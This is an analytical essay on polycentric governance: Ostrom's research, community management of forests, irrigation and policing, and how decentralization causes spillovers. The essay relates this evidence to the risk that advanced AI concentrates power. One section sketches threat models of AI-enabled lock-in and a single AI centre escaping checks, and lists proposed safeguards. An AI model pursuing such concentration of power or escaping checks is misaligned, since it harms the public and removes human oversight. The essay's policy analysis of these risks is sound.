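# Polycentric Power as a Safeguard Against Centralized Optimization by Advanced AI

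## What polycentric power is and what it is supposed to protect against

Polycentric power is an arrangement in which many partly independent bodies make decisions and none controls the rest. Each body, called a centre, has authority to decide for some group, and it may be a village association, city, firm, agency or state. *Practicing Polycentric Governance* (Bruns, 2018) gives ordinary examples, including federal countries whose states govern themselves, metropolitan areas where public agencies and specialized contractors divide up services, irrigation systems with several layers of water organizations, and forests or fisheries that a community and a government agency run together.

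Defenders of polycentric power usually present it as a safeguard. If one body decides for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone, and so does its malice if the wrong people take control of it. With many centres of power, someone can still object, try something different, or leave. The argument is much older than AI, but AI could create a single decision-maker far more competent than any past planning office, and perhaps far harder to remove.

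### The 1961 definition

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, seems to have coined the word "polycentricity" in essays collected as *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). The word entered the study of government ten years later, in a debate about American cities. Reformers saw duplication and waste in the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of a typical metropolitan area. They wanted to merge them into one metropolitan government, an ideal nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that someone should study how the existing arrangement worked before condemning it. They proposed to treat it as a polycentric political system, one with "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) still uses that wording as its starting point.

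The definition requires only that the centres be formally independent. Ostrom and colleagues treated it as an empirical question in each case whether the centres act independently in practice or form an interdependent system. Centres might compete, sign contracts and cooperate, or take their disputes to a central mechanism such as a court. To the extent that they do, their behaviour becomes coherent and predictable, and they can be called a system.

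Counting the centres on an organization chart is a poor way to judge how polycentric a system is, because it can have many centres for one decision and only one for another. Lakewood, in Los Angeles County, incorporated as a city in 1954 and bought its municipal services from the county, and other new cities did the same. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with support services, at a set price. Each city could buy policing elsewhere or provide it itself, so many centres decided how much to buy, but there might be only one deciding how the patrols operated. If the county police had adopted a bad practice, every city that bought patrols would have had it at once, despite their separate contracts.

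A government can also lose its formal independence. Los Angeles built southern California's first major aqueduct on its own and offered the water to adjoining communities only if they merged into the city, giving up their separate governments. Opposition to this condition blocked further projects on the same terms. To bring in water from the Colorado River, the next big source, the region's cities negotiated as a coalition and set up a joint water district to build the aqueduct.

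In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article he wrote with two co-authors had neglected the general rules within which independent centres adjust to one another, and the question of who enforces those rules. His revised account distinguishes systems by how they distribute coercive power. In a monocentric system, one office or body holds the final monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the law. In a polycentric system, many bodies hold limited powers of this kind and none has the monopoly. Real countries mix the two. Ostrom also denied ever having assumed that polycentric systems are efficient. He argued that their efficiency depends on whether the size of each government matches the reach of the problems it handles, whether governments cooperate where all would gain, and whether some further body can settle their conflicts.

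Some later scholars build effective coordination into the definition of polycentricity, so a badly coordinated set of centres does not count as polycentric. Others, as Baldwin and colleagues note, treat coordination as an empirical question. The first approach makes "polycentric systems work well" close to true by definition, because it excludes the failures. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, offers the label "proto-polycentric" for systems that have many centres and mutual adjustment but may or may not deliver the hoped-for results. The right definition for judging a safeguard is this looser one, which requires only that many formally independent centres take one another into account, whatever the results.

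### Terms that sound similar

The World Bank's *An Introduction to Decentralization Multi Level Governance and Intergovernmental Relations* defines decentralization as the transfer of authority, responsibility and resources from central government to local bodies. The central government can usually reverse this transfer. *Polycentric Polity* (Eusepi and Wagner, 2011) argues that decentralization remains monocentric because it keeps a locus of control. For example, if a ministry lets its district managers set their own budgets but can take the budgets back next year, the managers' power lasts only as long as the ministry likes how they use it. That power therefore does little to protect against the ministry itself.

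Local powers are harder to revoke in a federation than in a unitary state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), a federal constitution typically divides final authority between member units and a common government, and neither side can alter the division alone, whereas the legislature of a unitary state can typically revoke local powers at will. The entry adds that federal protections are imperfect, because federal courts rule on who may decide what, and their rulings often shift some power to the centre. Scholars disagree about how far federalism and polycentricity overlap. Eusepi and Wagner consider federalism genuine only where governments compete openly and no hierarchy overrides the competition. McGinnis does not count a federation as polycentric if it is strictly nested, with every unit fitting neatly inside a larger one up to a single national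 source of authority. Polycentric systems also include bodies that are not layers of a federation, such as special-purpose districts, professional associations and religious organizations.

A system can also fail to be polycentric because it is merely fragmented, with authority scattered among centres that do not adjust to one another. For example, a city may discharge its sewage just downstream of its own boundary, where the people affected have no say. An effect like this, on people outside the centre that caused it, is called a spillover. McGinnis does not call overlapping authorities polycentric if they cannot coordinate to any appreciable degree.

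In international relations, a multipolar system has more than two great powers, usually at least four or five, according to the Munich Security Conference's 2025 report. This definition doesn't depend on whether the powers share any rules or how each one governs at home. Five nuclear-armed dictatorships would form a multipolar world, even though each would be about as monocentric as a state can get. Four or five rival AI developers, each under one chief executive, would likewise be multipolar as a group but monocentric internally.

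### What can go wrong with a single centre

Polycentric power is usually proposed as a safeguard against centralized optimization, in which one decision-maker chooses actions for a whole system to maximize one stated objective. A city traffic office does this on a small scale when it sets every traffic light from one control room to minimize average driving time. Drives may well be shorter than if each district timed its own lights. But the objective includes only what someone wrote into it. If that is only driving time, the office gives no weight to a child waiting to cross outside a school, and there is no second office timing its lights differently to make the omission visible.

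Much of the evidence for dispersed control comes from a different setting, common-pool resources, which shrink with use and are hard to fence off. Almost anyone can fish in a lake, for example, and each fish one boat catches leaves fewer for the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, a collaborator of Vincent Ostrom, became known for her field studies of people who manage such resources themselves.

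Vincent Ostrom had two reasons for distrusting a single centre of power, and they may hold up very differently as AI improves. One concerns information, and resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners lack knowledge of particular places and moments. People at the top can attend to only so much and become overloaded, while their subordinates slant reports to please them. The centre therefore loses track of what is happening, and then loses control. Ostrom allowed one exception, a command structure with an all-knowing observer at the top and perfectly obedient subordinates. In 1972 these conditions effectively ruled the exception out, but very capable AI might come close to meeting them.

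The other reason is that a constitution cannot reliably bind a unitary government. The government enforces the rules, so it can exempt itself whenever it likes. Thomas Hobbes accepted this and concluded that the sovereign stands above the law. Ostrom instead adopted a solution from James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, which was to split the government into bodies that act independently and can each block the others, so that the officials of one can enforce the constitution against the officials of another. He added courts in which individuals can challenge officials, and citizens prepared to disobey an unlawful order and risk the punishment. Better information would not remove the need for these checks, because even a sovereign who knew everything could break its promises without anyone being able to stop it.

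McGinnis lists six persistent weaknesses of polycentric systems: unequal power among groups, a bias towards small changes, great complexity, social divisions that the system cannot bridge, failures of coordination, and a lack of clarity about which values should take priority. Citizens may struggle to work out which official to blame. Having many centres also does not prevent capture, in which a small group controls a public decision for its own benefit. A rich and well-organized group can sometimes play the centres off against one another.

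### Three claims in one

People who call polycentric power a safeguard tend to run together three claims:

- **Average performance:** dispersed control gives better results than central control in the ordinary run of cases.
- **Worst outcomes:** dispersed control makes the very bad results rarer or smaller, whatever it does to the average.
- **AI-enabled centralization:** handing decisions to one centre equipped with advanced AI gives up both of those benefits.

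They can come apart, as some invented numbers show. Say ten fishing villages each write their own rules, and each has a 10% chance of ruining its fishery, independently of the others. A national ministry, better staffed, would write one set of rules for all ten, with a 5% chance of getting them ruinously wrong. The villages lose one fishery in ten on average and the ministry loses half of one, so the ministry wins on average performance. But the chance of losing all ten fisheries is one in twenty under the ministry and one in ten billion under the villages. Someone who can tolerate a scattering of local failures but not a general collapse should prefer the villages, even though they are worse at the job. (The word "independently" is what produces the one in ten billion. If all ten villages copy their rules from the same handbook, most of the advantage disappears.)

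Published studies mainly measure average performance, and their findings are mixed. Baldwin and colleagues collected 179 empirical articles and read 112 of them closely. Many case studies found that polycentric arrangements improved sustainable resource use or the capacity to adapt, often only where there were good ways to coordinate. Others found them ineffective or harmful, and some from the global South found that reforms made in the name of polycentricity had displaced the authority of local users. Most of the studies covered two years or less, so they are poorly suited to testing the claim about worst outcomes. Nearly all studies that short will miss a disaster that happens once in fifty years, under either kind of government.

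The claim about AI also assumes that a central system could not provide the same benefits in another way. It might provide one of them by writing different rules for each of the ten villages to suit its lake. On average, those rules might work as well as the villagers' own or better. But all ten sets would come from the same AI, so a single flaw in it could ruin all ten lakes at once.

### The long-term version

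People who think about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future, make a broader claim: civilization is more resilient when power is fragmented, because no individual or small group can then dominate or destroy it. On this view, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI all look dangerous because they give a few people enormous destructive power. Concentrated power also makes lock-in possible, where people can no longer leave a bad arrangement or would lose too much by leaving. Past concentrations of power tended not to last, because rulers had to work through other people and eventually died. Alexander's empire, for example, did not outlive him. An AI could avoid both limits because it can copy itself and need not die.

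If the argument is right, an AI that faithfully serves its developer is still dangerous, because it concentrates power in that developer, and an AI with bad aims does little harm as long as its power stays small. The emphasis then shifts from giving AI good values to limiting what any one AI, or its owner, can do. Suggested ways to do this include a society of AIs that check one another, AIs trained to be averse to exercising power, fewer worldwide dependencies, and eventually settlements in space too far apart for anyone to rule them all. Another suggestion is a "policeman" AI, strong enough to stop every other AI from accumulating power. This is hard to reconcile with the other suggestions, since the policeman would itself be the greatest concentration of power in existence, and its safety would depend on its builders getting its values right.

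A deeper problem is that the argument uses "power" to mean both the power to command and the power to destroy. Spreading authority among many centres works against a dictator, who relies on command. But spreading dangerous capability in the same way could arm a lone terrorist, who can destroy with a pathogen without commanding anybody. The argument also has no settled way to count centres of power. If a billion copies of one AI each exercise a little power, that might be a billion small powers or a single very large one. This raises again the 1961 question of whether formally independent centres actually act independently.

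### Why the order of judgement matters

As of December 2026, AI models can act as agents, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a full day or longer. They have also settled famous open problems in mathematics. A central office can therefore buy analysis and monitoring that once required a large staff. More than a billion people already use AI. A handful of companies own the strongest models, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect, so a central office that delegates to them cannot be sure what they will do.

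It is sounder to start with the record of dispersed and central control among humans than with those capabilities, because AI can only take away benefits that existed. That record helps show which decisions belong with local centres and which need a wider one. We can then ask whether AI removes the reasons for leaving decisions local, and whether it brings formally separate centres under the control of one. Any checks that remain need testing, because centres that rely on the same few models may fail together. The choice of designs for spreading AI capability and dividing authority over its use comes last because it depends on all of these answers.

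## Judging whether local users manage shared resources better than the state

The claim that dispersed control performs better on average rests largely on studies of police departments, irrigation canals and forests, many of them by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues. These studies make it hard to presume that governments manage shared resources better than the users do. They give less support to the stronger claim that users generally do better, because communities and governments seldom manage the same kind of canal or forest. In most of the best studies, the local managers also hold rights that a state grants and defends.

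### Police departments in American cities

Reformers who wanted to merge metropolitan governments expected large police departments to be better and cheaper. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom's group compared large and small departments serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and others made the same comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across several performance indicators, the researchers found no large centralized department that outperformed the smaller ones.

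The group also studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so the duplication that reformers complained about was mostly absent. For services that officers provide directly to the public, the most efficient departments in areas with many departments got more output from the same inputs than the most efficient departments in areas with few. For radio communication and crime laboratories, areas with only a few producers were more efficient. So a metropolitan area might do best with many departments running patrols but very few crime laboratories.

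Elinor Ostrom's explanation was that small and medium-sized cities monitor costs and results more closely, and that unhappy residents can move to another city. A small city can also drop a contractor that serves it badly, which a neighbourhood inside a large city can't do. These benefits come from having several centres to choose from. Studies of forests and canals mostly compare small managers with big ones, rather than one centre with several. A village council that runs its own forest, for example, may be the only centre that forest has.

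### The commons game

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding more animals to it. Many readers of his "tragedy of the commons" concluded that users could not save such a resource themselves, so officials would have to impose rules. Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker built a laboratory version of the problem to find out what people do when they can talk to one another.

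Eight players each receive some tokens and divide them between two uses. One pays a fixed return per token. The other is the commons, where the return per token falls steadily as the group puts more in. The experimenters set the payoffs so that a token in the commons earns more than the fixed return as long as the group puts in fewer than 72 tokens in total. In suitable units, the difference is 72 minus that total.

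The group's extra earnings are therefore the total multiplied by (72 − total), which is largest at 36 tokens, where it equals 36 × 36 = 1,296. If the players share those 36 tokens equally, at 4.5 each, each earns 4.5 × 36 = 162. A player who then adds one more token earns 5.5 × 35 = 192.5, a gain of 30.5. The other seven lose 4.5 each, or 31.5 in total, so the extra token benefits the player who added it but lowers the group's earnings by 1.

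The temptation lasts until everyone has put in 8 tokens, or 64 in all. Each player then earns 8 × 8 = 64, and switching to 7 or 9 tokens would yield only 63. This is the Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The group's extra earnings have fallen to 64 × 8 = 512, about 40% of the possible maximum.

Players who could not communicate started out even worse than the theory predicted, putting in more than 64 tokens. After ten rounds, the experimenters let some groups talk face to face, and joint earnings rose a great deal. The theory had predicted no change, because each player still decided in private and nobody could enforce a promise. Players often kept their agreements, and when the total was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was.

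Punishment without discussion worked much less well. When players could pay a fee to fine someone else, they did so often, though the theory predicted they never would, and the cost of the fining cancelled out the gains. A few of the fines looked like revenge on players who had behaved well. Groups that could talk and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the optimum even after subtracting the fines. However, a group that can agree on a penalty system may already be better at cooperating than one that can't.

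Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran similar games with more than 200 forest users in rural Colombia, who behaved much as the students had. In a further experiment with two colleagues, people in five villages could talk before deciding how long to spend harvesting in an imaginary forest. People in five other villages faced an outside rule that set the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for breaking it. The villagers under the outside rule harvested more than those who could talk. The inspection rate was realistic for rural areas of poor countries, so the result is a good reason to be wary of weakly enforced rules. The experiment didn't compare talking with a rule that officials enforced most of the time.

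### Irrigation in Nepal

Nepal allows a comparison outside the laboratory because farmers built and run many of its canals, while a government agency built and runs others. Wai Fung Lam (1998) scored both kinds of system on the physical condition of the canals, water delivery, and agricultural productivity. Delivery included whether water reached the "tail end", the fields furthest from the source. Farmers there depend on everyone upstream to limit how much they take, so a dry tail end is good evidence that cooperation has broken down.

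After adjusting for environmental differences between sites, Lam found that the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures. Later researchers extended the database to 229 systems and found the same pattern. Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* reports another large comparison. Three times as many farmer-run systems as agency-run ones got abundant water to the tail end in winter and spring, when water is scarce. Lam also found that farmers in self-run systems broke the rules less and trusted one another nearly twice as much.

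Regmi's explanation is mostly about incentives. Agency officials have little money or staff and gain little from building long-term relations with farmers, so they tend to write one simple rule for everybody and then neglect to enforce it. Farmers whose crops and planting dates don't fit the rule break it.

An American-funded project at Chiregad, in the district of Dang, shows how good engineering can make irrigation worse. The project built permanent headworks and cement-lined canals in an area that five farmer-run systems already served. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the five systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

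Some of the older figures are weaker evidence than their frequent citation suggests. Shui Yan Tang coded published case studies of irrigation and rated 18 of 25 farmer-managed systems (72%) as high performers. The published figures for 12 government-managed systems conflict, giving the share of high performers as 40% but the number as 7, which would be 58%. If 58% is right, the farmers' lead could easily be due to chance.

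The condition of a canal also depends on its river. Regmi compared farmer-run irrigation systems in Chitwan, where some rivers run east to west across flat ground and flow all year, while others drop steeply from the northern hills, shift course and shrink in the dry season. The systems on the gentler rivers had better infrastructure and higher productivity, but the farmers on the steeper rivers followed their own rules more closely. Judging self-government by harvests alone would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

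### Eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom originally hoped to identify the specific rules that made local management succeed. Her team had recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do, and no particular rule went reliably with success. She therefore looked for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight "design principles". In the later version, which Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás refined, they are:

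1. **Boundaries:** people know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Fit:** the rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
3. **Participation:** most people affected by the rules can help to make and change them.
4. **Monitoring:** users, or people who answer to them, watch both how much everyone takes and what state the resource is in.
5. **Graduated sanctions:** a first offence brings a very light penalty, and repeated offences bring heavier ones.
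6. **Conflict resolution:** users have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes.
7. **Recognition:** the government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nesting:** where the resource is closely tied to a larger system, several layers of organization share the work of governing it.

The last of these is an early statement of nested governance, in which local bodies keep their own rules and wider bodies handle matters that cross local boundaries.

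Cox and his co-authors reviewed over 100 studies that had assessed the principles, and two-thirds of them supported the idea that robust systems have most of these features and failures do not. This is encouraging, but it's a count of verdicts and doesn't measure how much difference any principle makes. The principles are also broad enough that a researcher who already knows a fishery survived may find it easier to see "clear boundaries" there. (Some of the dissenting studies may have erred the other way. Cox's team thought they had read the principles too rigidly.)

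Publication habits could also bias such a count. *What drives participation in community-based forest management?* (Bhusal, Parajuli and Sills, 2025) reviewed 47 statistical studies and found signs of this. Factors tested many times were statistically significant in roughly 40–45% of tests, while some tested only a few times were significant every time. The review covers why people take part in managing forests, so it doesn't settle whether the forests do better as a result.

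### Who gets which forest

Tanya Hayes (2006) tested the popular recommendation to save forests by turning them into government-owned protected areas. Hayes compared 76 legally protected, government-owned forests with 87 other forests and found no statistically detectable difference in vegetation density. Foresters or ecologists who had supervised measurements at each site rated the density on a five-point scale.

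This undermines the idea that a forest must become an official park to survive, but it's weaker evidence for community management than later citations sometimes imply. *Impact of community-based forest restoration on stand structural attributes* (Ahmad, Xu and Ekanayake, 2024) describes the 87 forests as community-managed, but they were a mix of public, private and communal land.

Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom (2005) studied what 178 groups of forest users actually did. Groups that did more monitoring tended to have denser forests, even after accounting for whether the group was formally organized, how heavily it depended on the forest, and how strong its social ties were. Guards may well protect trees, but a group with a rich forest also has more reason to post guards, and a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

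A more general problem is selection bias, which arises when the forests that communities manage already differ from those the state manages. In a hypothetical set of 100 forests, half are easy to protect and half are hard. Easy forests stay healthy 80% of the time and hard ones 40%, whoever manages them. If communities manage 40 easy forests and 10 hard ones, 36 of their 50 will stay healthy, or 72%. The state has the other 10 easy forests and 40 hard ones, so 24 of its 50 will stay healthy, or 48%. Communities appear to do better by 24 percentage points, even though who managed the forests made no difference.

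The bias can also run against communities. Ahmad and colleagues studied nine forests in Sri Lanka where the communities had received degraded land in and near the forest boundaries and the state had kept the cores. State-managed plots held about 80 tonnes of tree biomass per hectare and community plots about 34. That difference mostly reflects the condition of the land each started with, so it is not a good measure of how well each managed its forest.

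Researchers deal with this mainly by matching places that looked alike beforehand, comparing land on either side of a boundary, or assigning a policy at random.

### Matching communities with similar ones

The largest test of community forestry comes from Nepal. In *Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal*, Oldekop, Sims and colleagues (2019) combined satellite and census data with records of more than 18,000 community forests. They matched subdistricts that had community forestry with subdistricts that lacked it but had similar social, economic and physical conditions at the start, then compared changes in forest cover and poverty between 2000 and 2012.

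Areas with community forestry had 37% less deforestation and 4.3% less poverty than expected from comparison areas. They were also 51% more likely to see both improve. The absolute differences are modest. According to the University of Michigan's *Community forest management reduces both deforestation and poverty in Nepal*, they come to 1.7 hectares of forest and 14 households in each administrative area.

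The average also obscures differences between places and between measures of forest health. Oldekop and colleagues found that community forestry prevented less deforestation where poverty had been high at the start, and more where the community forests were larger and older. *Knowledge and Perception of Forest Users Towards a Collaborative Forest Management* describes deforestation continuing in the Terai, Nepal's lowland belt, even as community forestry helped to slow it in the hills. Another matching study, *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation*, found higher biodiversity under the programme but perhaps less stored carbon.

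Matching can balance only what researchers have measured. If the villages that took up community forestry were already better at working together, and the census didn't measure this, some of the 37% is due to that earlier cooperation. Comparisons between kinds of ownership have a similar weakness. *The role of property rights in shaping the effectiveness of protected areas*, a study of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, notes that comparing protected and unprotected land under one kind of ownership shows what protection achieved there. It can't show which kind of ownership works best, because private and communal holdings are in different places.

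### Comparing two sides of a boundary

Neighbouring strips of land usually share their climate, roads and population, so comparing land on either side of a boundary between two kinds of management gives a sharper comparison. Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2005), in *Does Decentralization Work?*, used this method in the Indian Himalaya, where forests under village councils lie beside state forests. They compared crown cover, the share of the ground beneath tree crowns, in about 270 pairs of strips on opposite sides of these boundaries. Each strip was 50 metres wide and 75 metres from the boundary.

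Before any adjustment, the state was ahead by about 5 percentage points. But the colonial officials who drew the boundaries had tended to keep the north-facing slopes, which hold more moisture and grow denser forest. After adjustment for this and other differences, the councils were 1.2 points ahead in broadleaved forest and 2.4 points behind in pine. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero, though the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a real difference of several points either way.

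Forest department officials argued that villagers spare their own forest by cutting wood in the state's. Somanathan and colleagues therefore looked beyond the boundaries and found no sign that state forests were thinner when more council forest stood nearby. They also matched whole blocks of state and council forest on features such as slope and population density. The two did equally well in broadleaved forest. In pine, council forests had 9 to 15 points more crown cover, but without the data from one heavily sampled valley, the difference fell to 4.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

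The difference in cost is much clearer. In 2002–03 the state spent 862 rupees per hectare on administering its forests, whereas council forests cost 65 rupees, including what the government spent on supporting the councils. The ratio is about 13 to 1, but state spending had recently jumped, and at its 1995–96 level the ratio would be closer to 6 to 1. The figures also leave out the time that council members spent in meetings. *Decentralization for cost-effective conservation* (2009), which reported this work, concluded that councils cost an order of magnitude less than the state and conserved forest no worse, and possibly better.

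In the same valleys, it wasn't enough for a forest to be local. Some villages had common land with no council or other formal management. Broadleaved forest under councils had about 12 points more crown cover than this unmanaged land, but in pine forest there was no significant difference. The councils did best where their members had something to gain. Broadleaved trees, mostly oaks, provide villagers with fodder and good leaf manure, and villagers believe the trees keep springs flowing. Pine is used mainly as building timber, which villagers could not sell and could fell only with permission that was hard to get.

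*Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath and Bayi, 2020) uses a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change in an outcome at a dividing line, in this case the border of an Indigenous territory. If forest loss drops abruptly at the border while the land itself changes only gradually, the territory's legal status is the likely cause. The paper also uses the dates on which territories received full property rights to compare forest loss over time.

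The study used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 and found significantly less deforestation just inside Indigenous territories with full property rights. Territories without full rights showed no such effect. ENN's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest*, a news report on the study, puts the average reduction at 66%. The estimate applies to land near the borders and may not hold deep inside a large territory. It could also be too high if loggers who stayed out of a territory cut more just beyond it, since that would widen the difference across the border without saving as many trees.

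Later studies support this conclusion. *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde, 2023) found that full collective rights also help cleared forest grow back. *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest of Brazil* (Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that formal land rights led to better outcomes in the Atlantic Forest too.

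### Assigning monitors at random

Random assignment deals with selection most directly. If a coin toss decides which communities adopt a practice, those that do and those that don't should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, used random assignment to test the fourth design principle. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others, in trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Three of the trials concerned forests, two groundwater and one surface water.

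Outside organizations, either NGOs or governments, introduced the programme. In most countries it began with community workshops. Selected residents were then trained and paid to monitor the resource and report back for at least a year. The researchers agreed in advance to use similar methods everywhere. According to Newswise's *Community involvement in natural resource management leads to less overexploitation*, the project also limited what they could do after seeing their results, which made it harder to choose an analysis because it gave favourable results.

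On average, monitoring modestly reduced resource use and modestly raised people's knowledge and satisfaction. Purohit's brief on the trials, *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, notes that the effects were largest where overuse was most acute. Stewardship (people's norms about protecting the resource and their willingness to help) did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru.

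In five countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up monitoring in every quarter of the year, but Brazil did not reach that level. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to take part when their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating, which suggests that the communities that most need help cooperating may be the hardest to help.

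These trials provide the best evidence that monitoring itself causes an improvement, even when the idea comes from outside the community. In each country, they compared monitored communities with similar communities that had the same national government but not the programme, so they don't show whether communities manage resources better than the state. A year is also too short to know whether people will keep monitoring once the payments stop.

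### The state's part in local success

In most of these studies, the state also has a role where local users manage the resource. The Himalayan councils, for example, needed government approval to form, and a government official presided over the election of their members. A council could fine people for breaking its rules, but if somebody refused to pay, its only legal recourse was to the government or the courts. This was so expensive that councils nearly always relied on social pressure instead. Some had trouble spending their own income because a state official controlled their bank accounts.

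The Amazon findings depend even more plainly on a central decision. Indigenous communities living on Indigenous land did not measurably reduce deforestation until the Brazilian state had completed the legal process and granted them full rights. This supports the seventh design principle, recognition, and suggests that a local centre can gain strength from a wider one. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) similarly argues that local fisheries management is more fragile without links to higher levels of government.

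State backing may help other kinds of owner as well. *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* compared several types of ownership with land in Amazonia that had no settled legal status. *Quilombola* land, a form of communal private tenure, generally protected forest best. Ordinary private ownership was associated with more deforestation in the late 1980s, but by the early 2000s it had also become one of the most protective types. The study suggests that Amazonia's particular environmental governance may explain this. If so, some of the apparent advantage of communal control comes from having any secure owner whom the state can hold to its rules.

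Labels can also mislead in the other direction, when governments announce decentralization but keep the important powers. Nagendra and Ostrom (2012), in *Polycentric governance of multifunctional forested landscapes*, argue that forest decentralization has mostly passed down responsibilities while governments have kept the rights. They contrast Guatemala, where municipalities could own forests and tax their use, with Bolivia, where municipalities had forestry duties but could neither collect forestry taxes nor fine lawbreakers. A study that scored both countries as "decentralized" would average two very different policies. Differences between governance models can also fade over time. *Access to Assets and Influence* compared protected areas around Annapurna and Everest that began with distinct models, and found that changes in law and policy had made them much more alike in practice.

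Nepal's irrigation systems come closest to a test of users acting on their own, because farmers built and ran most of the country's early canals with little state involvement. Even there, the alternative was an agency that Regmi describes as short of money, staff and incentives. Good evidence shows that local users can match or beat such an agency, often for much less money. None of these studies tested a central manager that knew local conditions well and enforced its rules consistently, which AI might make possible.

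The Himalayan councils also show how easily a state can withdraw its support. From the late 1990s, the government created many new councils on paper without the villagers' informed consent, and in 2001 it gave forest officials powers that reduced the councils' autonomy. Somanathan and colleagues measured crown cover in 1998, mostly in forests that councils had run under the older, looser rules. The savings they found were real, but the councils could not stop the government from changing the arrangement that produced those savings.

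## Deciding which decisions to leave local and which to centralize

Local control has also failed in several well-documented cases. The four main causes are spillovers, capture, weak capacity and outside pressure, and they need different remedies. A river that picks up more sewage whenever a new county border crosses it is an example of spillover, while a village that can't afford to patrol its forest has weak capacity. Only spillovers are, in themselves, a good reason to hand the decision to a wider body.

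### Rivers that cross county borders

The number of counties in Brazil rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, mostly because existing counties split. The splits moved borders closer to some water-monitoring stations, so *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) could compare pollution at the same station before and after a border moved. The paper measures pollution by the oxygen that microbes consume as they break down waste in the water, a measure that mainly tracks sewage. Counties affect it largely through zoning, because they decide whether settlements without sewers may grow beside the river.

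A mayor who cares only about the county's own voters has little reason to stop sewage entering the river just before it leaves the county. Pollution rose by 1.5–3% for every kilometre closer to the border where the river left the county, and by about 3% for each extra border between two monitoring stations. For a typical station, a split that added one border and cut the distance to the exit from 6 km to 3 km raised pollution by about 9%. Counties don't split at random, but the pattern was absent in the years before a split. It was also absent for measures of soil erosion, which a county can't easily shift to one end of its territory.

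A national framework of rules doesn't necessarily prevent free riding. The United States lets individual states take over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act. Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005) estimates that free riding by those states made water quality 4% worse.

Brazil responded by encouraging river-basin committees, where upstream and downstream counties negotiate with other water users. Pollution rose by about 2.1% per kilometre towards the border where there was no committee, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3% where there was one. However, only 339 of the 5,989 observations came from places with a committee, and the difference between the two rates was not significant either. *Inter-jurisdictional coordination in the management of natural resources*, an earlier paper on the committees, found mixed effects on water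 quality, though organic pollution seemed to fall. Lipscomb and Mobarak also report that the border effect disappeared where neighbouring mayors belonged to the same party, but their published coefficients are too small to produce that result.

### Districts that sold permission to log

After President Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesia gave its districts much more power, including control of the local forest offices that check logs and issue transport permits. Many districts then split, and the number on the main forest islands grew from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008. *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2012) used satellite images to measure the effect on deforestation, since official figures miss illegal logging. Each additional district in a province raised deforestation there by 8.2% and lowered the local price of logs by 3.3%.

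Their explanation is that district officials compete to sell logging permits, legal or otherwise. Suppose, as an invented example, that a truckload of logs costs 10 to cut and sells for 100 minus the number of loads cut in the whole province. A single official controlling the province would make the most money by allowing 45 loads, because allowing more would lower the price too far. If two officials each control half the province, each does best by allowing 30 loads, for a total of 60. With four officials, the total is 72. Each official ignores the others' losses from the lower price, just as players in the commons game ignored the losses their extra tokens caused the rest of the group.

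Inexperience in the new districts' offices doesn't seem to explain their forest loss, because the effect grew over time and the newly separated part of a district was no more likely to lose forest than the old part. Deforestation also rose in zones where all logging was illegal, so a change in official logging policy can't be the whole explanation.

Competition between centres tends to increase the supply of whatever they sell. This was useful when Californian cities were shopping for police patrols, but harmful when Indonesian loggers wanted permits, because a logger needed permission from only one district. Burgess and colleagues note that if loggers had to bribe every district along the route, adding districts could reduce logging. The division of powers that Vincent Ostrom took from Madison similarly restrains action because each body can block the others. Having many centres can therefore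 restrain a harmful act if each can veto it, but can encourage the act if approval from any one of them is enough.

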